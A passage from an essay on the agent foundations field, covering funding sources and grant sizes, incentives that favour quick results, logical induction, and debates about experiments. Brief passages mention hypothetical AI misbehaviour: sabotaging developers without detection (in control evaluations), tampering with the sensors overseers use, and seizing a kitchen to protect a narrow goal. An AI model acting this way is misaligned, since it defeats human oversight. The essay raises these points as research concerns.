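Neither study gives much reason to expect more collaboration between programmes. At Harvard, the effect was stronger for people in the same clinical area. In political science, a conference appeared to double the chance of working with someone from the same theme, while the effect across themes was not statistically significant. That pattern disappeared when Campos and colleagues included only people who had certainly attended, so it isn't reliable. Each theme also had roughly 70 or 80 participants, more than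 the whole of Agent Foundations 2026, so people from different agent foundations programmes may be more like people in the same theme than people in different themes.

The organisers of ILIAD could test whether small-group discussions between research programmes lead to collaboration. For one afternoon, they could randomly assign participants to small groups that mix the programmes and ask each person to explain a result that someone else might use. Two years later, they could check whether people from the same group had worked together more often than people from different groups. One conference would produce too few collaborations to tell, but the organisers could combine results from several years.

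## Funding, employers and the pressure for quick results

Agent foundations researchers need year-round income, but few organisations have paid them for this work since MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024.

### After MIRI

In August 2024, Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month. MIRI's discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and since then he had spent more of it applying for grants and looking for work. He had no funding yet, so he opened a Patreon page where readers could pay him, though he didn't expect it to become his main income.

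Grants and donations later paid for his research in 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, almost a year before he needed the money, he began raising funds for 2027 on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. He said he could manage for longer than the grants lasted, but even someone with his record had to start looking for a year's pay that early.

A commenter under MIRI's newsletter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team's researchers came to think they would be better off in their own organisation than in one whose leaders had lost hope in their work. The commenter was helping them find a legal sponsor, and expected them to start with a loose umbrella organisation and perhaps become a proper team later. Another commenter warned against pushing the researchers towards a shared agenda, saying it would be a good sign only if it emerged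 by itself.

AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network), which later ran the seminar at Hostačov, began as an organisation for several of these researchers. It got little when it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has independent assessors advise wealthy donors on where to give. Individuals applied separately. The table shows what the fund recommended for the recipients closest to agent foundations.

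| Recipient | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AFFINE | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | None listed |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | None listed |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $207,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 | None listed |
| Dovetail | None listed | $1,019,000 |
| Total | $1,667,000 | $1,929,000 |

The list for 2024, the year the team left MIRI, includes $103,000 for Eisenstat and nothing for AFFINE. Neither Demski nor Garrabrant appears by name on any of the three years' lists, although some of AFFINE's money may have gone to them.

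The totals are larger than descriptions of the field as starved of money would suggest. Payor received almost the same amount twice, so a researcher probably costs the fund's donors about $205,000 a year. At that rate, the 2026 total would pay for about nine researchers, nearly as many as the ten people MIRI used to have. But the money is unevenly spread, and three of the six recipients in 2025 have no grant listed for 2026. The fund doesn't state how long each grant is meant to cover, so some of those three may still be living on their 2025 grants.

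The field also depends on very few donors. All the money in the 2025 column came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026, about 93% came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, including $1 million of Dovetail's grant. If either man stopped giving, the field would have trouble replacing his money.

#### How the fund decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each assessor specifies how valuable an extra dollar would be for every application, and the donor specifies how far to defer to each assessor. An application can therefore do well with a few enthusiastic supporters, even if most assessors would give it nothing.

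This seems to have helped AFFINE. The six assessors on the main track, who included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI, recommended only $43,000 for it. Three others, on a track for applications concerned with freedom, recommended $161,000. One of those three, Zvi Mowshowitz, has written that he values agent foundations research. The remaining $40,000 came from an average of everyone's views. The main-track assessors did support other work in the field, recommending $251,000 for Eisenstat, which was more than the freedom-track assessors recommended for him.

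### What a shared employer adds

A researcher with a grant still needs someone to handle accounts, taxes and contracts. Some of this work can be done by a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations for a project and takes legal responsibility for it. The seven recipients in the table used six different charities. One of these charities is MIRI, which received half of Eisenstat's 2025 grant and all of his 2026 grant, so its leaders seem to have been willing to host one programme, though not the whole team.

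A sponsor doesn't usually provide colleagues, or staff to do the jobs a researcher is bad at. Demski recorded most of his 2025 project's meetings to publish videos explaining his research agenda. He disliked listening to himself, found editing difficult, and had put only two videos online by January 2026. An employer with one person responsible for communication could have published the videos months earlier.

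A shared employer can also protect people from a lost grant. Suppose that five researchers each have an 80% chance of renewing their grant every year, and that the decisions are independent. Working separately, each of them needs a year's salary in savings to survive a refusal, or five salaries in all. If they pool their money, a reserve of two salaries is enough unless three or more lose their grants at once. The chance that it is enough in any one year is

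$$0.8^5 + 5(0.2)(0.8)^4 + 10(0.2)^2(0.8)^3 \approx 94\%.$$

However, the decisions may not be independent. Five people with the same employer can lose their jobs on the same day, as MIRI's team did, and five people with the same donor are not much safer. Demski also lost months of research to MIRI's internal discussions, which an independent researcher would have avoided. An employer is therefore most valuable when it has several donors and its leaders believe in the work.

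### How deadlines choose the problems

Money can affect what researchers study as well as how many of them there are. AFFINE's organisers argue that it pushes newcomers away from foundational work, and their argument has four steps:

1. Funders and colleagues reward legible output, and most training programmes expect it within a few months.
2. In an unsettled field, the only predictable way to produce such output quickly is to accept an existing framework and solve problems within it.
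3. The missing frameworks are what the field most needs, and people looking for one may have nothing to show for a long time.
4. Newcomers who could have helped to find one therefore move to problems that already have one.

AFFINE describes the incentives as "heavily tilted" against open-ended research by people who take their own confusion seriously.

In December 2024 Wentworth made a similar case in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on good basic concepts and then progress much faster, but he now considered that hope basically dead. He compared most researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

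Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a grant or training programme. Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it knows. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and stays. Funders keep paying him because they can see his results, but nobody can easily measure whether those results reduce the danger.

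This selection could be strong. Suppose that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones. Each year, 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on tractable ones get a result that a funder can recognise, and funders drop the rest. After two years, two people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the tractable ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from half to 6%, although nobody changed their mind about what was important.

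Wentworth thought selection was only part of the explanation, because he also saw individual newcomers turn away from hard problems. His example is Carol, who works on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she tells herself that the easier version will still be useful, or that future AI systems will deal with the rest. Wentworth thought that if someone argued her out of one reason, she would find another.

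The two explanations call for different remedies. Longer grants would help if funders drop Alice too soon, but money won't change much if Carol turns away within seconds. She needs either different training or a mentor who notices when she turns away. Wentworth preferred to recruit people who can see how to start on the hard problems. He thought this took roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, whereas most recruits came through university effective altruism clubs. He also wanted the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that people working on easier problems would not set its standards.

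It is hard to say how much of this is true. Wentworth assumed that most of the field avoids the important problems, and acknowledged that he was speculating about other researchers' thinking in a way that was unfair from their point of view. He also noted that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. As evidence, he said that physicists quickly see footholds when they understand the problem, but someone can see a foothold that isn't there. The argument also can't fully explain funding, since Wentworth, Eisenstat and Demski all found money for theoretical work.

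### Why funders want to see something

Good and bad groups can look alike from outside. A funder who ignores visible results therefore has to rely on reputation, confidence or friendship, which aren't obviously better ways to judge a group.

Suppose one obscure research group in five is good. Over three years, a good group has a 50% chance of producing something an outsider can check, and a bad group has a 10% chance. If a group produces such a result, the chance that it is good rises from 20% to 56%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 12%. With these numbers, a visible result is strong evidence that a group is good, while three years without one is fairly weak evidence that it is bad. A funder could reasonably give more money to groups with results without closing all the others.

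Assessors also have little time. Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that his second round as an assessor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had more than twice as many applications as his first, in 2021. He spent well over the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied on rules of thumb. Under those conditions, a clear result greatly helps an application, even with an assessor who likes theory.

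#### What the calls for proposals ask for

Open Philanthropy (2025), now called Coefficient Giving and one of the largest funders of AI safety, published a guide to 21 research areas for its call for technical proposals. It starred its favourites and advised applicants to avoid certain other topics, for which it had a high bar. The first four areas in the guide are all starred, and all concern bad behaviour in language models.

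One of them is control evaluations, which test whether an AI could sabotage its developers without getting caught if it tried. Proposals had to include a set of valuable tasks with opportunities for harm, a team that designs safeguards, and a strong opposing team that controls the AI. An applicant can tell from these requirements what a finished project would look like, but someone trying to find out what a goal is can't describe the result in advance, because working out that description is most of the research.

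Other funders, such as the UK AI Security Institute, leave more room for theory. Every grant in the table above is for "general support", which doesn't require the recipient to produce a particular result. Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, so he can support experiments through one group of grant evaluators and theory through another.

#### Local knowledge

Because obscure work is hard to judge, Mowshowitz wanted donors to use what they know personally. A donor's money is more likely to make a difference if it supports research whose value others can't see, because the opportunities everyone recognises probably have funding already. He also wanted donors to give worthy individuals money without conditions, based partly on their past work. In his experience, having to justify themselves repeatedly distracts people at best and usually distorts their work.

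*Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) extends this to part-time grantmakers, who give away other people's money in subjects they know well. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants would do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because any one grantmaker knows a limited number of people and fields.

The obvious risk is favouritism, particularly in a field of a few dozen people. *Steve Petersen Seeking Funding* asks for money to free Petersen, a philosopher, from some of his teaching. Its writer has collaborated with him and can explain why his theory of abstraction matters to other researchers, but also calls him a friend and admits to possible bias. A donor who relies on this kind of knowledge has to accept some bias, but could ask a second expert from a rival research programme before making a large grant.

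### What $500,000 would buy

The table shows what the 2023 dialogue's hypothetical $500,000 would buy if it were all spent on one thing, estimated from published grants, stipends and requests.

| Use | Price | Based on | Number for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher for a year | $205,000 | Payor's two grants | 2.4 |
| One semester's relief from a course | $12,000 | Petersen's request | 41 |
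| One fellow for three months | $9,000 | PIBBSS's 2022 stipend | 55 |
| Support for one conference | $30,000 | A 2026 grant for a conference on applied category theory | 16 |

These figures aren't fully comparable. A stipend doesn't cover mentors or organisers, and a conference may have income besides the grant. The figure for the researcher may include expenses as well as salary.

AFFINE is asking on Manifund for enough to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months while they find mentors and plan its next seminar. At the American federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, that is about $7,500. The request doesn't say what the seminar itself would cost. If food, lodging and travel for a month cost $3,000 a person, a seminar for 30 participants would cost $90,000, and $500,000 would pay for five. This assumes that the organisers and mentors work for almost nothing, and a programme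 that relies on that will probably lose them.

Paying for relief from teaching looks like the best bargain. If a course takes up a fifth of a professor's working time, $12,000 buys a fifth of a semester, or $120,000 for a full academic year of research. That is much less than $205,000 because the university pays the rest of the salary. But it only works for academics who already want to do the research, and one day a week may not be enough to rethink a basic concept.

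The same budget might also have to pay for the dialogue's two staff. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would leave $300,000. That could pay one researcher for a year ($205,000), relieve professors of teaching five courses ($60,000) and support one conference ($30,000), with $5,000 left over, or it could pay for the ten placements in the trial of Reverse MATS. The first option would add slightly to what already exists, whereas the placements would test something new.

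By 2026 the sum was no longer large for the field. It was about a quarter of that year's total in the table of grants, and the same size as Eisenstat's grant. A new donor with $500,000 might do more good by promising two or three people longer-term salaries than by adding another programme.

### Remedies and who pays for them

#### Longer grants

In the invented group of 100 newcomers, yearly reviews would leave fewer than one person on the hard problems after three years. If funders waited three years before reviewing anyone, about 24 of the 50 people on hard problems (49%) would have a result by then and would remain.

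Waiting costs more because funders also pay people who are making no progress. Grants with yearly reviews use 184 researcher-years of funding over the three years, enough for only 61 people on three-year grants. If half of the 61 worked on hard problems, about 15 would still be there at the end. So the longer grants do much better on the same budget, assuming the hard problems are worth the money.

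The nearest documented case is the two years of funding that Demski arranged from several sources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs on a yearly cycle. For its 2026 round, it set a deadline of 22 April and expected to announce its recommendations in September (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Someone who lost a job at the end of June would miss that round and, if the next one followed the same calendar, wait more than 14 months for an announcement. The fund can make faster "speculation grants" before a round ends, and Wentworth received $200,000 of his $258,000 this way in 2025.

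The fund also offers some money as matching pledges, which the recipient can claim only by raising money elsewhere. In 2025 it offered PIBBSS $20,000 outright and $994,000 as a match. Matching may reduce dependence on one donor, but it rewards people who are good at persuading outsiders, the pressure AFFINE complains about. None of the grants in the table above has this condition.

#### A research hub

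AFFINE hopes to build a hub in the long term and to use its network to create and support research organisations. Neither the hub nor its planned fellowship has opened. AFFINE is currently asking for two months of minimum wage, so it is far from being able to employ anyone permanently.

Dovetail is in a better position. Its 2026 grant would pay its September 2025 team of five for about a year at $205,000 each, or for longer if they cost less. But it has its own research agenda, so researchers with different interests might not fit. The umbrella organisation discussed in 2024 would have hosted them whatever they worked on. MIRI, Lightcone Infrastructure (the charity that runs the Alignment Forum) and others now receive money for such researchers separately. If two or three of these sponsors shared an office and a reserve fund, they could provide much of what an employer does without anyone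 having to agree on a research agenda.

#### A university home

A university can offer a stable salary, as well as students and colleagues who know the relevant mathematics. It also expects publications that the academic's discipline recognises, so an academic may escape pressure from funders but face pressure to publish in journals. A professor with a permanent post is freer than almost anyone to spend five years on one definition, but has usually spent a decade or more producing work that others can easily evaluate in order to get that post.

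Some academics, such as Marcus Hutter, work on agent foundations from university posts, but no university seems to have a centre for the field in the broad sense. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes $5,000 for a related programme at Vanderbilt University on formal epistemology and AI safety. The UK institute's grants are far larger, but only some go to theory. Paying universities to release professors from teaching would be a cheap way to find out which of them would do more of this work if they had the time.

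#### Prizes

A prize lets a donor pay for success without guessing who will succeed. It works best when everyone can agree on what counts as success. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's sister company is offering between $5 million and $20 million for starting a system in which frontier AI companies inspect one another for security risks. Judges should be able to tell whether such inspections have begun. Tallinn will pay at least $5 million of the prize, which is more than the fund recommended over two years for all the grantees in the table combined.

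Nobody seems to be offering a comparable prize for agent foundations. A donor could offer one for proving a well-defined theorem, but that would draw people towards problems that already have a framework. A prize for the best new definition would need judges whom rival groups trust. Prizes also pay nothing during the work, so they favour people with savings or a permanent job.

Mowshowitz's idea of paying for past work avoids some of this, because nobody has to specify the achievement in advance. Each year, a panel could review work from five years earlier and pay for whatever other researchers now rely on. An award of three years' salary would also give winners the time most of them lack. The panel would still have to decide which work had proved valuable.

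## Unclear problems and weak tests of progress

A panel can reward work that proved valuable only if its members broadly agree on which problems mattered. Thomas Kwa, the alignment researcher who saw unwarranted helplessness in the 2023 dialogue *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, thought the field should discuss which problems matter before anything else. If he is right, the field needs agreement on its problems more than it needs mentors or money.

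### Problems before programmes

Kwa argued that building a field depends on how important and solvable its technical problems are, even when the field is young. He thought a paradigm forms when researchers with many viewpoints develop a sense of which problems matter, then try many approaches until one solves several of them. Alex Altair suggested something similar in *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, a conversation with a collaborator called Elizabeth. He said a paradigm could be defined as a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems, and that a branch of mathematics could have a paradigm in this sense.

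Kwa wanted a conversation in which participants would name the field's most important problems as specifically as possible. They would say how far each problem appealed to their curiosity about agents, which techniques had shown promise, and where a neuroscientist or a category theorist could help most. He offered three problems to start with:

- Find a sound notion of a goal with limited scope. People have such goals all the time, but nobody can say exactly what they are.
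- Find a mathematical model of agents that keeps the good properties of logical induction and adds others.
- Study how capable and how corrigible an agent can be if it has no preference between some of its options.

He also wanted to ask whether approaches such as infra-Bayesianism had achieved much for their complexity, and guessed that probably none had.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel agreed with Kwa. He said the three participants had been testing a new website feature for dialogues and had mostly concluded that it wasn't worth the effort, but he was open to the conversation Kwa described. In the participants' defence, they had said at the start that they would assume the field was valuable and discuss only how to strengthen it.

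To illustrate Kwa's objection, suppose that 30 people work in the field and six of them have chosen problems that matter. Hiring another 30 who choose equally well would raise that number to 12, but so would helping six more of the original 30 choose problems that matter.

However, someone has to find out which problems matter, and Kwa himself describes this as happening through many people trying many approaches. A field may lack agreed problems partly because it has very few researchers. His objection is therefore stronger as an argument about what to do first than as an argument against hiring.

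### Where problems should come from

Nora Ammann thought that researchers need a strong enough "signal" from AI risk to guide their choice of questions, because some ways of studying agency are much more relevant to alignment than others. Matt MacDermott agreed, and wondered whether newcomers from other disciplines should start from agency at all. They could learn the basic problems of alignment first, then study agency only if it seemed a good way to attack those problems with their skills.

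A commenter called aysja disagreed and wanted more people to puzzle about agency without a particular alignment goal in mind. She argued that if nobody knows the right basic concepts, a problem stated in today's concepts may be the wrong one. Emphasising a few problems could also make everyone think alike, and researchers who decide too early what they are looking for may miss surprising facts about agents. She pointed out that Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday had all explored their subjects in an open-ended way before anyone had a theory of them. She accepted that concrete problems would be useful once the field had more of a foundation.

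Shannon, Darwin and Faraday are weaker support than they seem. Shannon developed information theory at a telephone company's research laboratory, so he worked close to practical problems. Darwin spent almost five years collecting specimens and observations on a voyage around the world, and Faraday was one of the great experimenters. Their work was open-ended, but they constantly corrected their ideas against observations, which someone trying to define a goal on a whiteboard can rarely do.

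The great scientists cited in support of open-ended research are famous because they succeeded. In a later debate, an anonymous critic pointed out that people hear about the abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and never about the rest. aysja replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few successes can be valuable enough to justify many failures. That is fair, but the argument then depends on how often each kind of project succeeds and how much its successes are worth. If 1% of open-ended projects succeed and 3% of targeted ones do, open-ended work is the better bet only if its successes are worth more than three times as much. Nobody has measured either rate, and neither can be estimated from a list of great scientists.

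Altair proposed separating the reason for doing the research from the way people do it each day. Most climate scientists want to reduce the harm from climate change, and they may choose a topic for that reason. But while they work, they are trying to understand the climate, and their journals don't reject papers for having no obvious use. He thought agent foundations should work the same way. Its researchers would ask how stable goals are, or whether a system can optimise strongly within limits, and would check now and then that the answers could still help. He thought a different field should study what humans want.

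This describes a sensible working day, but agent foundations has nothing like the temperature record, which lets climate scientists find out when a model is wrong even if they never think about policy. An agent foundations researcher who stops asking whether the work could help with AI has little else to keep the work relevant. Altair's arrangement therefore needs more frequent checks than a climate scientist would make, which brings him closer to Ammann's position.

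Another commenter wasn't sure that the work had to be tied to AI risk. They compared the field to non-Euclidean geometry, in which mathematicians explored a strange world for its own sake and learned something about the real one. That is a respectable reason to do mathematics, but people who donate to reduce the danger from AI would need another reason to fund the field.

### What a clear success looks like

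Logical induction is probably the field's best example of a result that outsiders can check. It began with a stated problem. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), its researchers had formalised two abilities they wanted a reasoner to have. It should notice patterns in what is provable, such as that a program can't output both 3 and 4, and statistical patterns, such as that the digits of π look random. They could achieve either ability fairly easily, but their simple methods seemed incompatible. About six months later, Scott Garrabrant had found a way to achieve both.

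#### The criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that sets daily prices between $0 and $1 for mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means the reasoner assigns it a 70% probability. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, keeps publishing proofs.

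Traders buy and sell at these prices. Let $s_i(\phi)$ be the number of shares in statement $\phi$ that a trader buys on day $i$ (negative if the trader sells), and let $P_i(\phi)$ be the price. Let $W$ be a scenario that makes each statement true ($W(\phi)=1$) or false ($W(\phi)=0$). By day $n$, the trader's profit in that scenario is

$$\sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\phi} s_i(\phi)\,\bigl(W(\phi) - P_i(\phi)\bigr).$$

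The trader exploits the market if this profit is bounded below but not above across all days and all scenarios that basic logic and the proofs published by each day still allow. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Suppose the reasoner prices both "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a gain of at least 20 cents. Until someone proves that the two statements exclude each other, there is still a scenario in which both are true and the trader loses 80 cents. But the trader can limit this risk by waiting for each pair to be settled before trading in the next. If the reasoner made the same mistake about infinitely many programs,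 the trader's profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such pairs sensibly, often long before it could run the programs.

#### The proof

Garrabrant and colleagues had to show that some algorithm can meet this standard, which isn't obvious because a statement can be about its own price. An example is "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy. If it is 60 cents, the statement is false and everyone should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market can't settle at any price.

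They solved this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. For example, a trader might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents, and shift gradually from buying to selling in between, so that at some price it does nothing. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders to a single combined trader and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain. For the awkward statement, the price stays extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient method can predict whether it will be slightly above or below.

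The algorithm is computable but, in its inventors' words, "ultimately impractical". It has to take account of a growing number of traders and uses its resources inefficiently. Most of the guarantees are about what happens eventually, with weak bounds on how long that takes, so even with an extremely fast computer they would reveal little about how good the prices are on a particular day.

#### Why others could check it

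Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind, some since the 1950s or earlier. The table shows how logical induction does on some of them.

| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency in the limit | Eventually gives every theorem a probability of 1 | Met |
| Statistical learning | Gives a far-off digit of π a 10% chance of being 7 | Met |
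| Self-trust | Expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | Met |
| Certainty from examples | Becomes certain of a general claim as it sees all the cases | Not met |
| Efficiency | Runs fast enough to use | Not met |
| Useful thinking | Spends its effort on questions that affect a decision | Not met |
| Impossible suppositions | Says something sensible about what would follow if a theorem were false | Unclear |

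Logical induction has 12 of the 17 properties and lacks three, and it is unclear whether it has the other two. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to be computable and unexploitable by efficient traders. The other ten of the 12 properties followed from these two, which is good evidence that the criterion describes something real. The criterion would be much less convincing if someone had adjusted it to fit one example after another.

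*Logical Induction* presents its own list of desired properties together with its solution. But the list includes some that its algorithm fails to satisfy, and many of the properties came from philosophers and computer scientists with no stake in the result. Earlier work had also shown that some of the properties conflict. A computable reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can't also learn certainty from examples, so that failure shouldn't count against this particular algorithm.

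A mathematician who knows nothing about AI alignment can therefore check whether the algorithm meets the criterion. Whether the criterion captures good reasoning is partly a matter of judgement, but the list gives people something specific to argue about. Neither the proof nor the list shows that the result makes AI safer.

#### What came of it

When MIRI announced the result, it saw a good chance of progress on old questions in decision theory and game theory, and was cautiously optimistic about alignment. One example was an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by watching them play chess. If the person makes a losing move, an AI that assumes perfect reasoning may conclude that they wanted to lose. With a model of limited reasoners, the AI could conclude that the person had missed something.

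The idea is still used in theoretical work. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restated the criterion more briefly. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later built a related theory of decision-making, in which an agent keeps testing efficient strategies and follows the ones that deliver the promised rewards. Logical induction was also among the topics of the field's 2026 conference in Pittsburgh.

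Progress toward MIRI's larger goals is harder to see. In 2023, seven years after the paper, Kwa still listed a model of agents with the properties of logical induction as an open problem. The question of impossible suppositions is also close to the puzzle of the agent that takes five dollars instead of ten, which was one reason for wanting such a theory. MIRI's leaders eventually lost hope that work like this would succeed in time. Researchers can evidently produce a first-rate result on a clear problem and still be unsure how much closer they are to their goal.

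### Can experiments help?

In August 2025, Altair tried to explain in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* why he found it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. He didn't think existing AI models displayed what he wanted to understand. In chemistry, everyday experience fits many theories of matter, so people need experiments to choose between them. But he thought researchers already had enough information about agents from spending their lives among them, and only needed to make sense of it.

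He mentioned two sciences as encouragement. Cosmologists developed a precise theory of the early universe without being able to intervene in it, and nuclear physicists got chain reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try. But cosmologists could make observations with telescopes, and physicists had been measuring nuclear reactions in laboratories for decades before they built a bomb. These cases show only that a theory can succeed without a full-scale trial when researchers have other data.

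#### The critic's dilemma

In the highest-rated reply, an anonymous reader who doesn't work on AI safety argued that for every good mathematical model of a complicated system there are a million similar-looking bad ones, and that researchers can tell them apart only by observation. Humans and language models are both somewhat intelligent and somewhat agent-like, and experiments on language models are cheap. Researchers can therefore test a theory of agency now if it applies to these systems. If it doesn't, they need a reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI, which could be just as messy.

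The reader also pointed out that nobody can work out by thinking alone how far existing AI systems behave like agents. They doubted the comparison with computation, because computation may be one of the few intuitive concepts that have a simple mathematical definition.

Altair answered that by experiments he had meant only things like training a neural network, not all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to look for applications as soon as he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years, he didn't have one yet, so he had nothing to test. He told another commenter, who had compared the field to string theory, that he wanted a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

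With this, Altair answers the charge that he doesn't care about reality. He also concedes much of the critic's argument, because if a theory makes predictions about current systems, experiments on those systems can refute it. Their remaining disagreement is about timing. Altair thinks experiments would be a formality until he has a definition, and the critic thinks they would help him find one.

#### Precedents on both sides

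Mateusz Bagiński, who later created AFFINE's seminar, gave an example that supports the critic on this point. Biologists noticed that an animal's energy use $B$ grows more slowly than its mass $M$, roughly as

$$B \propto M^{3/4},$$

so an animal 16 times as heavy needs only about eight times as much energy. Physicists and biologists later derived this pattern from the way that blood vessels and similar networks branch. The surprising measurement came first and told the theorists what to explain. Bagiński found Altair's comparison with computation plausible, but he thought that a theory of agents might turn out more like this and that nobody could know in advance.

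The history of computation was also less helpful to Altair than he had assumed. He had written that Alan Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers, but two commenters doubted this. One remembered from a biography that Turing designed his theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, who had asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given statement follows from the rules of logic. Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident of his version. If the commenters are right, the field's favourite precedent supports Kwa. Although Turing ran no experiments, he had a question that other people had already stated, and everyone could recognise an answer.

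In the debate, the critic quoted an old comment in which Richard Ngo warned against treating intelligence like physics. Ngo replied that he had changed his mind dramatically and now wanted to treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind doesn't settle the question, but the critic can no longer cite him as a supporter.

#### One prediction

Cole Wyeth offered a concrete test based on Solomonoff induction, the theory behind AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence and giving shorter programs more weight. Wyeth had predicted that language models would imitate this ideal reasonably well from examples in their input, without extra training. He reported that they apparently do, and hoped to see a follow-up experiment.

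This shows that ideas from the field can lead to predictions about existing AI, though Wyeth himself called the connection "very loose". A good general-purpose predictor should do reasonably well on many kinds of sequence, so someone unfamiliar with Solomonoff's work might have made the same prediction.

Three months later, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a response to Altair, concluded from the comments that people had not settled what kind of field agent foundations is.

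### Lists, criteria and tests

#### Public lists of problems

Altair had already published a list of problems in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He included a problem only if solving it could plausibly reduce the risk from AI and if he might be able to solve it with his tools, mainly probability, computability and the theory of systems that change over time. The problems include how to measure the amount of optimisation inside a system, how to tell from a single snapshot whether a system will start to optimise, and how to prove that anything that succeeds in a wide range of worlds must build a model of the world it is in.

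Another of his questions, whether a powerful optimiser can have an inherently limited domain, is very close to Kwa's question about goals with limited scope. A field could build on this kind of overlap, although two people are not a consensus and one may have influenced the other.

The Moonshot Alignment Program and Dovetail also publish problems, so the field has lists but no agreement between them. The groups could easily find out how much they agree. If five groups each submitted ten problems and marked which of the other 40 they would count as real progress if solved, the problems with three or more marks would make a reasonable shared list. The rest would still be worth publishing, because a problem that only one group cares about may be the one aysja hopes somebody will find.

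A list can also go out of date. One commenter told Altair that interest in optimisation had peaked around 2019 or 2020. The commenter added that a language model counts as an optimiser in several ways, during training and while answering a question, but that few useful conclusions follow from this. Whoever keeps a shared list should therefore ask every year or two what people would do differently if they had the answer to each question on it.

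#### Criteria for a solution

A problem is much more useful if people know what would count as solving it. Altair wants a definition to match intuition and give a clear answer on test cases, including a ball rolling down a hill, a gas at a constant temperature, biological evolution and the whole universe. If he can't convince other people, he also takes that as a sign that he may still be confused. This last test is useful but weak, since a small group of friends can convince one another of a mistake.

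The work on logical induction suggests a stronger method: listing the wanted properties separately and looking for conflicts between them. For example, an AI with the limited goal of making one cup of coffee should stop after making one, shouldn't seize the kitchen to protect the cup, and should give the same limits to any AI it builds to help. A definition of limited goals that allows any of these failures isn't a solution. A proof that no capable agent can have all three properties would also be progress, just as Garrabrant and colleagues learned from earlier impossibility proofs which property to give up.

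However, a list that gives precise criteria for its easier problems could draw people away from the vague ones, because people prefer problems whose solutions others can recognise, and funders reward this. A partial remedy is to count a good set of criteria for a vague problem as a result in its own right.

#### Tests of theoretical claims

A test is only informative if the result would be unlikely if the theory were wrong. Suppose a theory has a 20% chance of being right, and it predicts some result with 90% confidence. If that result had an 80% chance even if the theory were wrong, seeing it raises the theory's chance of being right to only 22%. If the result had a 10% chance if the theory were wrong, seeing it raises the theory's chance to 69%, and not seeing it cuts the chance to about 3%.

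Researchers should therefore look for predictions on which their theory disagrees with a sensible outsider, and publish them before anyone tests them. An empirical alignment researcher could then run the experiment, which would also address Altair's complaint that running experiments isn't his kind of work. Someone with only a draft definition of "agent" can do a smaller test by listing which animals, programs and companies it ought to include before working out what it implies, and then checking how many it gets right.
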